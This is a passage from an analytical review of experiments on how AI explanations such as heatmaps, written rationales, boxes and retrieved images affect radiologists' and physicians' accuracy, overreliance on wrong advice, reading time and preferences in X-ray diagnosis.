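The accuracy results suggest the same thing. When the advice was wrong, participants did worse as explanation correctness rose, and the effect was stronger for heatmaps than for text. On its own, this could reflect difficult images, because a real white area in the lung makes it easy for a wrong explanation to score well for correctness and would tempt a doctor to accept the wrong finding even without a heatmap. Comparison with participants who received the advice alone is a better guide, because they read similar X-rays without any explanation.

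A poor heatmap can work as a warning only if heatmaps are also worse when the AI is wrong. The radiologists' ratings suggest that they are, but the radiologists had already judged the advice when they rated the heatmap, and those who thought the advice was wrong answered a different question about the heatmap. A doctor using the AI does not already know whether the advice is right. Chapagai and colleagues measured how concentrated the heat was, which doesn't require judging the advice, but this measure was little help in telling false alarms from correct findings. Absurd heatmaps would expose an AI's errors, but they may be too rare to help much.

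The doctor then has to interpret the heatmap correctly. A patch over healthy lung is harder to dismiss than one over the shoulder, because it looks much like a patch over a faint pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, who led the experiment that used a deliberately biased AI and cases of hospitalised patients, told Michigan Engineering that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Her results suggest that reviewing explanations is a weaker safeguard against bad advice than regulators hope.

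The same reasoning misleads doctors when the AI is right. A network can diagnose aspiration correctly while its heatmap highlights the wrong area, and a doctor who has learned to distrust strange heatmaps will reject the diagnosis. This confusing case is part of the reason doctors did 4.9 points worse with heatmaps when the explanation and advice did not match.

Showing text next to the heatmap might reduce this problem. If the text describes an opacity at the right base and the heatmap highlights the same spot, the doctor knows where to look and what to look for. If the locations differ, at least one is wrong. Kayser and colleagues believe that participants combined visual and textual cues in a similar way, but they did not record whether the text and the heatmap indicated the same place, so the experiment can't confirm this.

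### Preferences and reading time

At the end, participants ranked the four AIs. The one with text came first on average, just ahead of the one with both explanations.

| Display | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Heatmap and text | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Heatmaps ranked slightly below no explanation. Participants also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. This low opinion may have protected them from the AI's mistakes, since people check an AI more carefully when they think it is unreliable. But odd patches in the heatmaps may also have caused the low opinion, by making the whole system look worse than it was. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

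Participants also preferred text when they rated individual cases, so the preference was not just an impression formed at the end. They tended to find explanations more useful in cases they got right, so their opinions had some connection with accuracy. They were no better at judging the usefulness of one type of explanation than another.

Participants took longer when the advice came with an explanation. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the advice alone, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Each increase was statistically significant except the last, so adding a heatmap to text took practically no extra time. Participants may have spent some of the time added by explanations on rating them. They did not take detectably longer over poor explanations than over good ones, which suggests that a poor explanation did not usually prompt a closer look.

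Text can save time when the physician has to write a report. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists reported chest X-rays using a model's full written reasoning and a structured report that they could copy and edit. They saved substantial time, even though they still confirmed every finding. Much of the saving probably came from the ready-made report. The radiologists remarked that with only a label such as "pneumothorax", they would still have had to find and describe the abnormality themselves.

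The reasoning sometimes also helped with the diagnosis. One radiologist noticed that the windpipe was shifted to the right only after the AI mentioned it. The radiologists also rated whether the AI had biased them towards incorrect conclusions, but such ratings are weak evidence on overreliance, because participants in *Fool Me Once?* gave their best ratings to the display with which they accepted wrong advice most often.

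### Longer rationales from language models

The text generator in *Fool Me Once?* wrote brief justifications in the style of a radiology report. General-purpose language models can write several paragraphs of reasoning, and two 2026 studies, neither limited to chest X-rays, tested how such reasoning affects radiologists.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, from various parts of the body. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

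- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, about 63 words long
- a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, about 209 words
- step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis, about 189 words

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). This seems to contradict Kayser and colleagues, whose participants did not benefit overall from text.

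Part of the difference comes from GPT-4's own accuracy. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so that extra correct answer could raise their average accuracy by as much as 4.5 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct (p = 0.016). But in the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out cases in which the AI made a larger difference.

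They conclude that reasoning helps radiologists recognise the AI's errors. The shares of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed support this only in comparison with the list:

| GPT-4's output | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations, and each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses. Radiologists were about as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis with several paragraphs of reasoning as with hardly any explanation, whereas text seemed to increase overreliance in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues.

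The task may explain why long reasoning did less harm here. The case descriptions already listed important findings, such as a mass behind the eye and several masses in the liver, and GPT-4 inferred a diagnosis from them. A radiologist could check that reasoning against the description and their own medical knowledge. But when an AI reports an opacity on a chest X-ray, the doctor has to decide whether the opacity is there.

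Spitzer and colleagues found similar benefits for radiologists with more than 12 years of experience and those with less, and specialists gained about as much on cases from their own field. They did not report whether experience helped radiologists reject wrong advice.

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital did examine this, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026). Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans with a language model's suggestion and rationale. In one set-up, GPT-5 was given a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o was given the images and was right in 27%.

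Better rationales made readers more willing to accept the model's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. With a higher quality score, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 1.71 times as high, and the odds of rejecting a right one were 0.79 times as high. A reader with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion would have a 63% chance with the better rationale. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a mass in a woman's chest wall as a synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

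A good rationale was just as effective when the model was right. In one case, a diabetic man had mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and three of five readers initially misdiagnosed him. All five gave the right diagnosis after seeing the correct suggestion and a rationale with the top score. These results match the earlier misleading and convincing combinations, except that the explanations gave radiological reasoning instead of a sentence from a report.

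Greater expertise multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54, which would lower the example reader's chance of accepting one from 63% to 48%. In this calculation, more expertise roughly cancels the effect of a better rationale, though the two scales are not directly comparable. More confident readers also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but the effect was smaller.

The odds ratios that AuntMinnie reports show that experts accepted fewer wrong suggestions overall, but not whether a persuasive rationale influenced experts less than it influenced other readers. Experts may have known the right diagnosis more often and needed the model less, while being just as open to a good argument when they were unsure. With only ten readers, it is also hard to separate expertise from other individual differences.

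## Retrieved cases against heatmaps

Heatmaps and written rationales present evidence for the AI's diagnosis. A system can also give physicians something to check it against, such as X-rays of other patients with that disease. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians interpreted chest X-rays under four conditions: with retrieved images of this kind, with a heatmap, with the AI's prediction alone, and without AI. They did best with the retrieved images when the prediction was right, but were right only about 25% of the time in every condition when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI fails, but the X-rays it got wrong may simply have been harder.

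### How the method works

The AI first names a diagnosis for the new X-ray, for example pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The system then searches a collection for X-rays that already have this label and shows them unaltered. The physician compares the patient's X-ray with the retrieved ones and decides whether it shows the same disease.

Both factors, the AI's retrieval and the physician's recognition, have to succeed. If the patient has a pneumothorax but the AI predicts an effusion, the retrieved images will show fluid at the base of the lung, and the physician should notice that the patient's X-ray looks different.

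The retrieved images don't reveal how the AI reached its diagnosis. A network that had responded to equipment at the edge of the X-ray would bring up the same kind of images as one that had responded to the fluid. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that this hardly matters for a single decision, because explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. Finding a path through a maze is slow, for example, but checking one that the AI has highlighted is quick. Fok lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed such a check, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In three others they did too, but a prediction with a confidence score also worked, so the explanation may have added nothing. In the remaining 21, people working with the AI did not do better than both.

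The 2-factor retrieval paper also argues that physicians can't verify a diagnosis from a heatmap. But its own method may not allow verification either, since Fok counts similar images and typical examples among the explanations that don't. The problem is like finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. A path to one exit doesn't show that it's the nearest, and Fok expects that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Diagnosis is often a similar choice between alternatives. Images of effusions can show that a patient's X-ray is compatible with an effusion, but the X-ray may look just as much like pneumonia, and the physician has no pneumonia images to compare it with.

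### Results when the prediction was right

The physicians came from various specialties and read 12 cases. The X-rays came from a public collection of more than 100,000 images that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, assembled at the US National Institutes of Health. The published accuracies are approximate:

| | Retrieved images | Heatmap | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, prediction right | 65% | 50% | 60% |
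| Other physicians, prediction right | close to heatmap | 70% | not stated |
| All physicians, prediction wrong | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Physicians with low confidence | 30% | 10% | 15% |

Physicians' overall accuracy with retrieved images was about 70% when the prediction was correct. It was also about 70% for physicians with up to roughly ten years of experience, and about 65% for those with more. It was above 70% on easy X-rays with a correct prediction. Accuracy was lower on hard X-rays than on easy ones with every display except the heatmap.

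These comparisons rest on few readings. Twelve cases and 69 physicians give at most 828 readings, or about 207 per condition if spread evenly, and each subgroup comparison uses only some of them. The next table shows roughly how many readings each group would need for the observed difference to reach p = 0.05, if every reading were independent.

| Comparison | Observed accuracy | Readings needed per group |
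|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, retrieved images and heatmap | 65% and 50% | 80 |
| Radiologists, retrieved images and prediction alone | 65% and 60% | 720 |
| Retrieved images, less and more experienced | 70% and 65% | 670 |
| Low confidence, retrieved images and heatmap | 30% and 10% | 30 |
| Low confidence, retrieved images and prediction alone | 30% and 15% | 60 |

If half the physicians were radiologists and half the predictions were correct, each condition would include only about 50 readings by radiologists with correct predictions. The advantage of retrieved images over heatmaps would then not be statistically significant, though it could be with a more favourable split. Their five-point advantage over the prediction alone is far too small to establish in an experiment of this size. So there is some evidence that radiologists do better with retrieved images than with heatmaps, but almost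 none that they do better with the images than with the prediction alone.

The results by difficulty depend on even fewer cases, because dividing 12 X-rays by difficulty and by whether the prediction was right leaves an average of three in each group. A single hard X-ray with an unusually good heatmap could explain why accuracy with heatmaps didn't fall.

### Why radiologists may have done worse with heatmaps

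When the AI's prediction was right and came with a heatmap, radiologists were about 20 points less accurate than other physicians. This result is unusual because radiologists did better than other physicians in the experiments with arrows and with the eight vignettes. The researchers conclude that heatmaps harm experts.

One possible reason is that radiologists look more critically at where the colour falls. Wang and colleagues turned their own network's heatmaps into boxes and compared them with boxes drawn by a radiologist. They counted a finding as located if at least a tenth of the heatmap's box overlapped the radiologist's. Even by this lenient standard, the heatmaps located 99% of enlarged hearts but only 46% of pneumothoraces and 16% of nodules. A heatmap may colour healthy lung even though the diagnosis of a nodule is correct, which Kayser and colleagues call a confusing case. A radiologist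 who sees this may reject the diagnosis, while an internist who is less sure where the nodule is may accept it.

If so, the heatmaps did poorly because they were inaccurate, and a heatmap that landed on the nodule might do as well as the retrieved images. The experiment can't test this without results for each X-ray and its heatmap.

### Physicians who were unsure

The researchers emphasize the result for physicians with low confidence, who were right about twice as often with retrieved images as with the prediction alone, and three times as often as with heatmaps. They suggest that the images remind physicians what a disease looks like.

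However, the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display may have affected who counted as unsure. Suppose a heatmap makes physicians more confident on moderately difficult X-rays but not on the hardest ones. Only the hardest would remain in the low-confidence group, and accuracy in that group would fall even if no diagnosis changed. Average confidence differed little between displays, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out.

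Asking about confidence before showing the AI's output avoids the problem. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues did something similar in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). They had 302 participants, mostly dermatologists, diagnose skin lesions first without AI and then with it, and used the time taken over the first diagnosis as a sign of confidence. The most experienced participants gained 13.4 percentage points from the AI's probabilities when they had been unsure and nothing when they had been confident. This makes it plausible that unsure physicians benefit most from AI, but the result concerns probabilities, not retrieved images.

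### Own expertise or harder X-rays

When the prediction was wrong, physicians were about as accurate with any of the three AI displays as without AI. This could be because they recognised the mistakes and relied on their own judgement, or because the AI failed on X-rays that most physicians misread anyway. At an unaided accuracy of 25%, three out of four readings are already wrong, so wrong advice can lower accuracy only on the remaining quarter.

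The researchers suggest that radiologists did so well with retrieved images and correct predictions because the questions the AI got right can be seen as easy. By the same reasoning, the questions it got wrong were hard, which would explain much of the drop in accuracy without any change in how physicians treated the AI.

The match at 25% is also not precise enough to rule out harm. If the AI was wrong on half the cases, each condition had about 100 readings of them, and the 95% interval for a difference between two conditions would be about 12 percentage points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a drop in accuracy from 25% to 13%, which would mean that wrong advice misled nearly half of the physicians who would have been right alone. The comparison also requires that the unaided 25% comes from the same X-rays, because an average over all 12 cases would not show how physicians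 do alone on the ones the AI gets wrong.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether physicians ignored the AI. A physician who would have wrongly diagnosed pneumonia without the AI, but adopts its wrong diagnosis of a mass, has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. A better test would compare how often physicians gave the AI's particular wrong diagnosis with and without seeing its advice. If they had relied on their own expertise, the two rates would be about the same.

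Physicians' confidence barely changed when the AI was wrong. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they noticed a problem, and the researchers worry that it could make physicians less vigilant. The researchers also describe non-radiologists as more vulnerable to incorrect predictions, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that physicians at every level fell back on their own expertise.

Experiments that separate the AI's mistakes from difficult cases have less reassuring results. Tschandl and colleagues took images on which the AI was right and changed its output to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Among 155 participants, the median change was a gain of 9.5 points with the real output and a loss of 6.3 points with the altered output. In the chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, accuracy on the same patients was about 60 to 70 points lower with wrong advice than with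 right advice. Physicians can be misled on cases they would otherwise get right, so the harder-cases explanation is more likely here.

### Errors in the labels

Labelling errors may also help explain why accuracy was 25% in all conditions. Wang and colleagues labelled the X-rays in the collection by using software to extract findings from written reports, rather than having radiologists label each image. A report may mention a disease that isn't visible on the image or omit one that is. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 images for each label in a later version of the collection. Judged generously, the label was correct for only 70% of the images labelled as an enlarged heart, 76% of those labelled as a nodule and 64% of those labelled as a mass. By a standard closer to clinical practice, the figures were 52%, 64% and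 46%.

Suppose 75 of 100 labels are right and the AI correctly identifies what is visible on 80% of images, whether or not the label is right. Scored against the labels, it will be marked wrong on 15 of the correctly labelled images and at least 20 of the mislabelled ones, so more than half of its apparent errors will be label errors. Physicians who read the mislabelled images correctly will also be marked wrong, with or without AI. This matters only if the experiment took its correct answers from the labels alone, and with only 12 cases, a radiologist could easily have checked each one beforehand.

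Wrong labels would also weaken retrieval. *Mind the gap*, a 2026 review of image retrieval in radiology, warns that even a very similar case can mislead if its diagnosis isn't reliable. Correctly labelled images can mislead too. Oakden-Rayner found that 80% of the images labelled as pneumothorax showed a chest drain, often with no other sign of the condition, probably because treatment had already succeeded. A physician who compared a new, untreated patient with these images might see little resemblance and reject a correct diagnosis.

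### Several retrieved images or one typical image

Typical example images did worse than boxes in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, whereas retrieved images did better than heatmaps in this study. The number of images may partly explain this. One image of a classic pneumonia shows a single form of the disease, and a pneumonia that is fainter or in another lobe may look quite different. Several images give the physician a better idea of how much the disease varies.

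In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked laypeople whether an AI had labelled everyday photographs correctly, and showed some of them the three most similar training images with the label the AI had chosen. Accuracy was 76.1% with these images, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with only a confidence score. But when the labels were dog breeds, accuracy was lower with the images (57.2%) than with the score alone (61.7%). Breeds can look so alike that three pictures of the wrong one may seem to confirm the AI's mistake. Chest X-rays also look alike to an untrained eye, so the method probably depends on physicians knowing which differences matter.

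The source of the label may matter too. Other physicians had recognised the disease in the retrieved images, so the labels don't depend on the AI giving the advice. Prinster and colleagues told physicians that the AI had found the typical image similar to the patient's, which meant asking them to trust its assessment of similarity as well as its diagnosis. A physician who doubts the AI has less reason to doubt a colleague's diagnosis of another patient, if the label records that diagnosis accurately.

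The physician's task also differs. With 2-factor retrieval, the physician compares images to confirm or reject one named diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues also tested retrieval without a named diagnosis, where participants had to work out the answer from similar lesions with known diagnoses. Their accuracy did not improve. They took 16.5 seconds per lesion, compared with 4.6 seconds when they saw the AI's probabilities, and they opened fewer of the retrieved images as the experiment went on.

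Retrieval may still help with harder comparisons. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, a 2025 study of CT scans of scarred or inflamed lungs, accuracy was 53.6% with retrieval and 35.7% without. These percentages match 15 and 10 correct answers out of 28, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With retrieval, readers spent 50 seconds less reading each scan but 50 seconds more looking things up, so the total time was unchanged.

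The simplest explanation for the different rankings is that the images were compared with different explanations. Retrieved images had no clear advantage over the prediction alone, so typical and retrieved images could be about equally useful, even though typical images did worse than a well-placed box and retrieved images did better than a badly placed heatmap.

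## What the experiments share and where they differ

Eight of the chest X-ray experiments compared one way of presenting AI advice with another. Numbers in the table are percentage points unless marked otherwise. A positive number means the display named first did better, and a dash means no figure is available.

| Experiment and readers | Displays compared | AI | X-rays with wrong advice | Effect with right advice | Effect with wrong advice | Time per X-ray |
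|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow experiment, 223 physicians | Arrows / no arrows | Simulated | None | +3.4 (radiologists), +5.7 (others) | Not tested | Not recorded |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 5 radiologists | Boxes / no boxes | Simulated | 12 of 90 | +2.7 on cancers | +5.5 on false alarms (p = 0.19), +12.3 on missed cancers, which had no box | Not recorded |
| Tang and colleagues, 10 radiologists | Text, score and overlay / text and score | Real | – | Overall only: area under the curve 0.80 / 0.77 | Not separated | Limited to 25 s |
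| Hong and colleagues, 5 trainees | Outline and heatmap / outline | Real | About 50 of 249 | Overall only: sensitivity +3.3 | Not separated | – |
| Prinster and colleagues, 220 physicians | Boxes / typical images | Simulated | 2 of 8 per physician | +7.5 | −2.5 (p = 0.39) | 19 s / 23 s |
| Senoner and colleagues, 113 radiologists | Heatmap and score / score | Real | 5 of 50 | +9.7 | −6.9 (no test reported) | 10.3 s / 10.7 s |
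| Kayser and colleagues, 85 doctors and students | Text / heatmap / both / advice alone | Real | 24 of 80 | Text about 2.4 above the other displays | Text 6.2 below heatmap | 42.8 s / 39.6 s / 43.1 s / 36.0 s |
| *2-Factor Retrieval*, 69 physicians | Retrieved images / heatmap / prediction alone | – | – | Radiologists 65% / 50% / 60% | About 25% with each | – |

### What the mark competes with

When the advice was right, physicians usually did better with a mark on the image than without one. The exceptions were the retrieval experiment, where radiologists did worse with heatmaps than with the prediction alone, and the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, where heatmaps made no detectable overall difference. In the other experiments, the gains ranged from 2.7 to 9.7 points, but each team compared its mark with a different display.

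The Melbourne results show how much the choice of comparison matters. With the overlay, radiologists had an area under the curve of 0.80, which was 0.03 higher than with the same display without it, 0.02 lower than with no AI, and 0.07 lower than with plain text. If Tang and colleagues had included only one of these comparisons, the overlay could have looked mildly useful, pointless or harmful.

The comparison display also limits how many errors a mark can remove. The next table shows how often physicians still answered incorrectly in cases where the advice was correct.

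| Mark | Errors without it | Errors with it | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on cancers | 4.9% | 2.2% | 55% |
| Boxes instead of typical images | 14.7% | 7.2% | 51% |
| Heatmap added to a score | 27.6% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Arrows, radiologists | about 10% | about 7% | about a third |
| Arrows, other physicians | about 21% | about 15% | a little over a quarter |

In percentage points, the largest gain is more than three times the smallest. As a share of the errors, the largest gain is only about twice the smallest, and the gains rank in a different order. The heatmap that Senoner and colleagues tested has the largest gain in percentage points mainly because radiologists who saw only the score rejected so much right advice. The shares are all too imprecise for their order to mean much, but they suggest that the experiments' results on right advice differ less than their headline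 figures do.

The marks also came from different sources: a radiologist placed the arrows and boxes, while real networks produced the heatmaps that Senoner and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues tested. Hand-drawn marks show what a well-placed mark can do, so Senoner and colleagues go a little too far in objecting that expert annotations prevent any conclusion about real explanations.

### The same eight patients

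The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the arrow experiment and the one by Prinster and colleagues all used the same vignettes. Together they included 708 physicians but only eight patients.

The agreement between arrows and boxes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with different patients. If the eight include unusually many findings that are hard to locate and easy to point at, marks will look good in both experiments for that reason. Adding more physicians would not fix this. In the statistical model of *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which included only six patients, the variance was 1.10 between patients and 0.60 between physicians, so the choice of X-ray mattered more than the choice of reader.

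Some of the physicians may also have been the same. In the invitations to the arrow experiment, the researchers asked people who had participated in 2021 not to take part, but the data were anonymous, so they could not check. They think it unlikely that anyone would have remembered the cases after two years, which seems reasonable.

Bernstein and colleagues and Senoner and colleagues used different patients from the arrow experiment and also found that marks help readers when the AI's advice is right. Their results therefore confirm the arrow experiment better than the experiment with boxes and typical images does, even though that experiment looks more similar to it.

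### Wrong advice

When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated effects of explanations differed in direction. Readers did slightly better with boxes than without them in the lung cancer pilot, but slightly worse with boxes than with typical images in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues. Readers also did worse with heatmaps than with a score alone. Any of these differences could be due to chance.

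The evidence also covers few images. Leaving aside the retrieval experiment, four experiments included marks and reported results for wrong advice separately for each display. Across those four, physicians saw a mark together with wrong advice on about 45 different X-rays, more than half of which come from Kayser and colleagues.

The AI's mistakes also differed in kind. The boxes in the lung cancer pilot marked false alarms, while Prinster and colleagues mostly had the AI name the wrong disease in a patient who was ill. Senoner and colleagues' AI made both misses and false alarms, and Kayser and colleagues' AI made only false alarms. A mark could plausibly help physicians reject one kind of mistake but make another more convincing, so an average of the four results would not be meaningful.

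### How accurate the AI has to be

If a mark helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, the two effects cancel at some level of AI accuracy. The following calculation of that level is this reference's own.

Let G be the gain in physicians' accuracy, in percentage points, when the advice is right, and L the loss when the advice is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the mark changes overall accuracy by

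p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L).

In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists followed 82.1% of right predictions with the heatmap and 72.4% without it, so G is 9.7. They overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions with the heatmap and 57.7% without it, so L is 6.9. The break-even point is 6.9 / 16.6, or about 42%. Their AI was right on 90% of the X-rays, so for every 1,000 X-rays, the heatmap would add about 87 correct readings where the AI was right and remove about 7 where it was wrong.

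This treats all errors as equally bad. If an error made after wrong advice is instead five times as bad as one made after right advice, L is multiplied by five and the break-even point rises to 34.5 / 44.2, or about 78%.

The same calculation works for other comparisons:

| Comparison | G | L | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, fivefold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap added to a score | 9.7 | 6.9 | 42% | 78% |
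| The same, with L at the top of its range | 9.7 | 15 | 61% | 89% |
| Boxes instead of typical images | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 63% |
| The same, with L at the top of its range | 7.5 | 11 | 59% | 88% |
| Text instead of the other displays | 2.4 | 6 | 71% | 93% |

The last row uses figures derived from those of Kayser and colleagues. Their AI was right on 70% of the X-rays, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

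L is by far the least reliable number here. For the heatmap, its rough 95% interval runs from a 1-point improvement to a 15-point loss. At the favourable end, the heatmap helps however often the AI is right, so there is no break-even point. At the unfavourable end, the AI needs to be right 61% of the time, or 89% if the loss is weighted fivefold. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of X-rays, and L is based on only five of them.

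G is also uncertain, though less so. The published test result implies a range of about 3.5 to 16 points. With G at the bottom of its range and L at the top, the break-even points would be 81% and 96%. G and L are unlikely to both be that unfavourable, but an AI with 90% accuracy could still fall below break-even if its mistakes do enough harm.

The calculation also assumes that physicians would respond to a worse AI as they did to this one. They probably wouldn't, since readers in Seoul followed a weaker AI less often than a stronger one. If physicians are warier of a worse AI, both G and L will change.

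The factor of five is only an example and may not match what people worry about. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary CT scan, but physicians can make either error after right or wrong advice. The heatmap reduced only false alarms, so someone who cares mainly about missed lesions would conclude that it neither helped nor harmed, whatever weight they put on wrong advice.

A hospital would need to choose carefully which accuracy to compare with the break-even point. If lesions were as rare as in ordinary practice, the AI that Senoner and colleagues used would be right about 93% of the time overall, but almost all of its flags would be false alarms. The heatmap might then help on the many X-rays the AI classifies as normal and do harm on the few it flags. Testing this would require separate values of G and L for flagged and unflagged X-rays.

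### Reading time

The results on reading time depend on the comparison. Physicians were faster with boxes than with typical images, about as fast with a heatmap and a score as with the score alone, and slower with a heatmap than with advice alone.

Looking at an explanation takes time, and a typical image with its text takes longer than a box. It is less clear why the heatmap added no time in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists may have made up the time by deciding sooner, or they may have only glanced at the heatmap.

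The reported times also cover different parts of the task. Prinster and colleagues left the first look at the X-ray out of their timing, and the times that Kayser and colleagues report may include rating the explanations.

The paper on the arrow experiment suggested that annotations might shorten reading considerably. No experiment in the table has found this when comparing annotated advice with the same advice unmarked. Any added reading time appears small, though. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants spent an extra 3.6 seconds per image with a heatmap, which comes to six minutes over 100 X-rays.

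### Following, rating and preferring

"Trust" has several meanings in these studies. Sometimes it means that physicians follow the AI, as when Chang Min Park speaks of "human trust in AI" in RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*. Elsewhere it is a rating physicians give on a scale. People also tend to take a preference for a display as a sign of trust in it.

An explanation's effect on physicians' decisions often differed from its effect on their ratings of the AI. The heatmap that Senoner and colleagues tested made radiologists follow the AI more often but hardly changed their stated trust. When the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate with boxes than with typical images, but they did not find the advice detectably more useful. Arrows improved both accuracy and ratings.

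Physicians' reported confidence in their own diagnoses responded even less. Bernstein and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would make radiologists more confident and that boxes would strengthen the effect, but they found hardly any change. The mark also had no detectable effect on confidence in the arrow experiment or in the one by Prinster and colleagues.

Preferences are stronger, but they are a poor guide to performance. Tang and colleagues state that preference and performance did not correspond in Melbourne. Participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues preferred text to heatmaps, although they accepted more wrong advice with text.

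The most detailed recent evidence on what physicians like comes from Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. They surveyed 33 participants, mostly practising physicians, with about one in seven still at medical school and about one in eight working in radiology. The participants saw chest X-ray diagnoses with a heatmap, a box, a written report, a conversation with a chatbot, or one of four combinations, and also without any explanation. They rated each display from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

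| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The box with a report scored highest on every quality. The heatmap alone scored lower than no explanation on everything except completeness. Similarly, participants in Kayser and colleagues' study ranked heatmaps last on average. Adding a report to the heatmap raised its score for practical use to 2.88, still well below the score for the box alone.

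Wagner and Schlippe conclude from the speed ratings that heatmaps slow down diagnosis, but they did not time anyone, so the ratings show only that physicians expect or feel a delay. Their participants also thought reports were faster than heatmaps. Kayser and colleagues did measure times, and their participants took about three seconds longer with text than with a heatmap, although the two studies used different texts.

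The participants also made diagnoses themselves, seeing one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each display. They trusted the incorrect diagnoses about half the time. Radiologists in the 2021 experiment accepted wrong advice shown without any mark at a similar rate, though the tasks differ too much for a real comparison. In this experiment, heatmaps were the least popular display and also led to the most false diagnoses. But even with the popular combination of box and report, 32% of the diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

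With only one incorrect diagnosis per display, a single difficult X-ray could decide which display does worst. The content of the explanations may also matter. One published example pairs the diagnosis "atelectasis" with a report that describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A physician could doubt that diagnosis from the text alone.

Physicians' wish for explanations is weak evidence that explanations protect them from false AI diagnoses. In the survey, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, but the same people accepted about half of the AI's false diagnoses.

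### More trust without better judgement

The pattern extends beyond chest X-rays. In their systematic review, Ud Din and colleagues sorted the results of studies that had explicitly measured an outcome by whether explanations improved it:

| Outcome | Studies | Improved | Mixed | No effect | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
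| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust rose in 24 of 33 studies and decisions improved in 23 of 34. These counts may not show that the two go together, partly because the review's count for decisions includes studies that compared an explained AI with no AI, as well as studies that compared it with an unexplained AI. In the first kind, the advice alone may have produced the improvement.

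In one study that the review lists as positive, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an improvement, but the prediction accounts for 5.2 of those 6 points. The remaining 0.8-point gain, after the heatmap was added, was not significant, and 31% of the changes that the heatmap prompted were for the worse.

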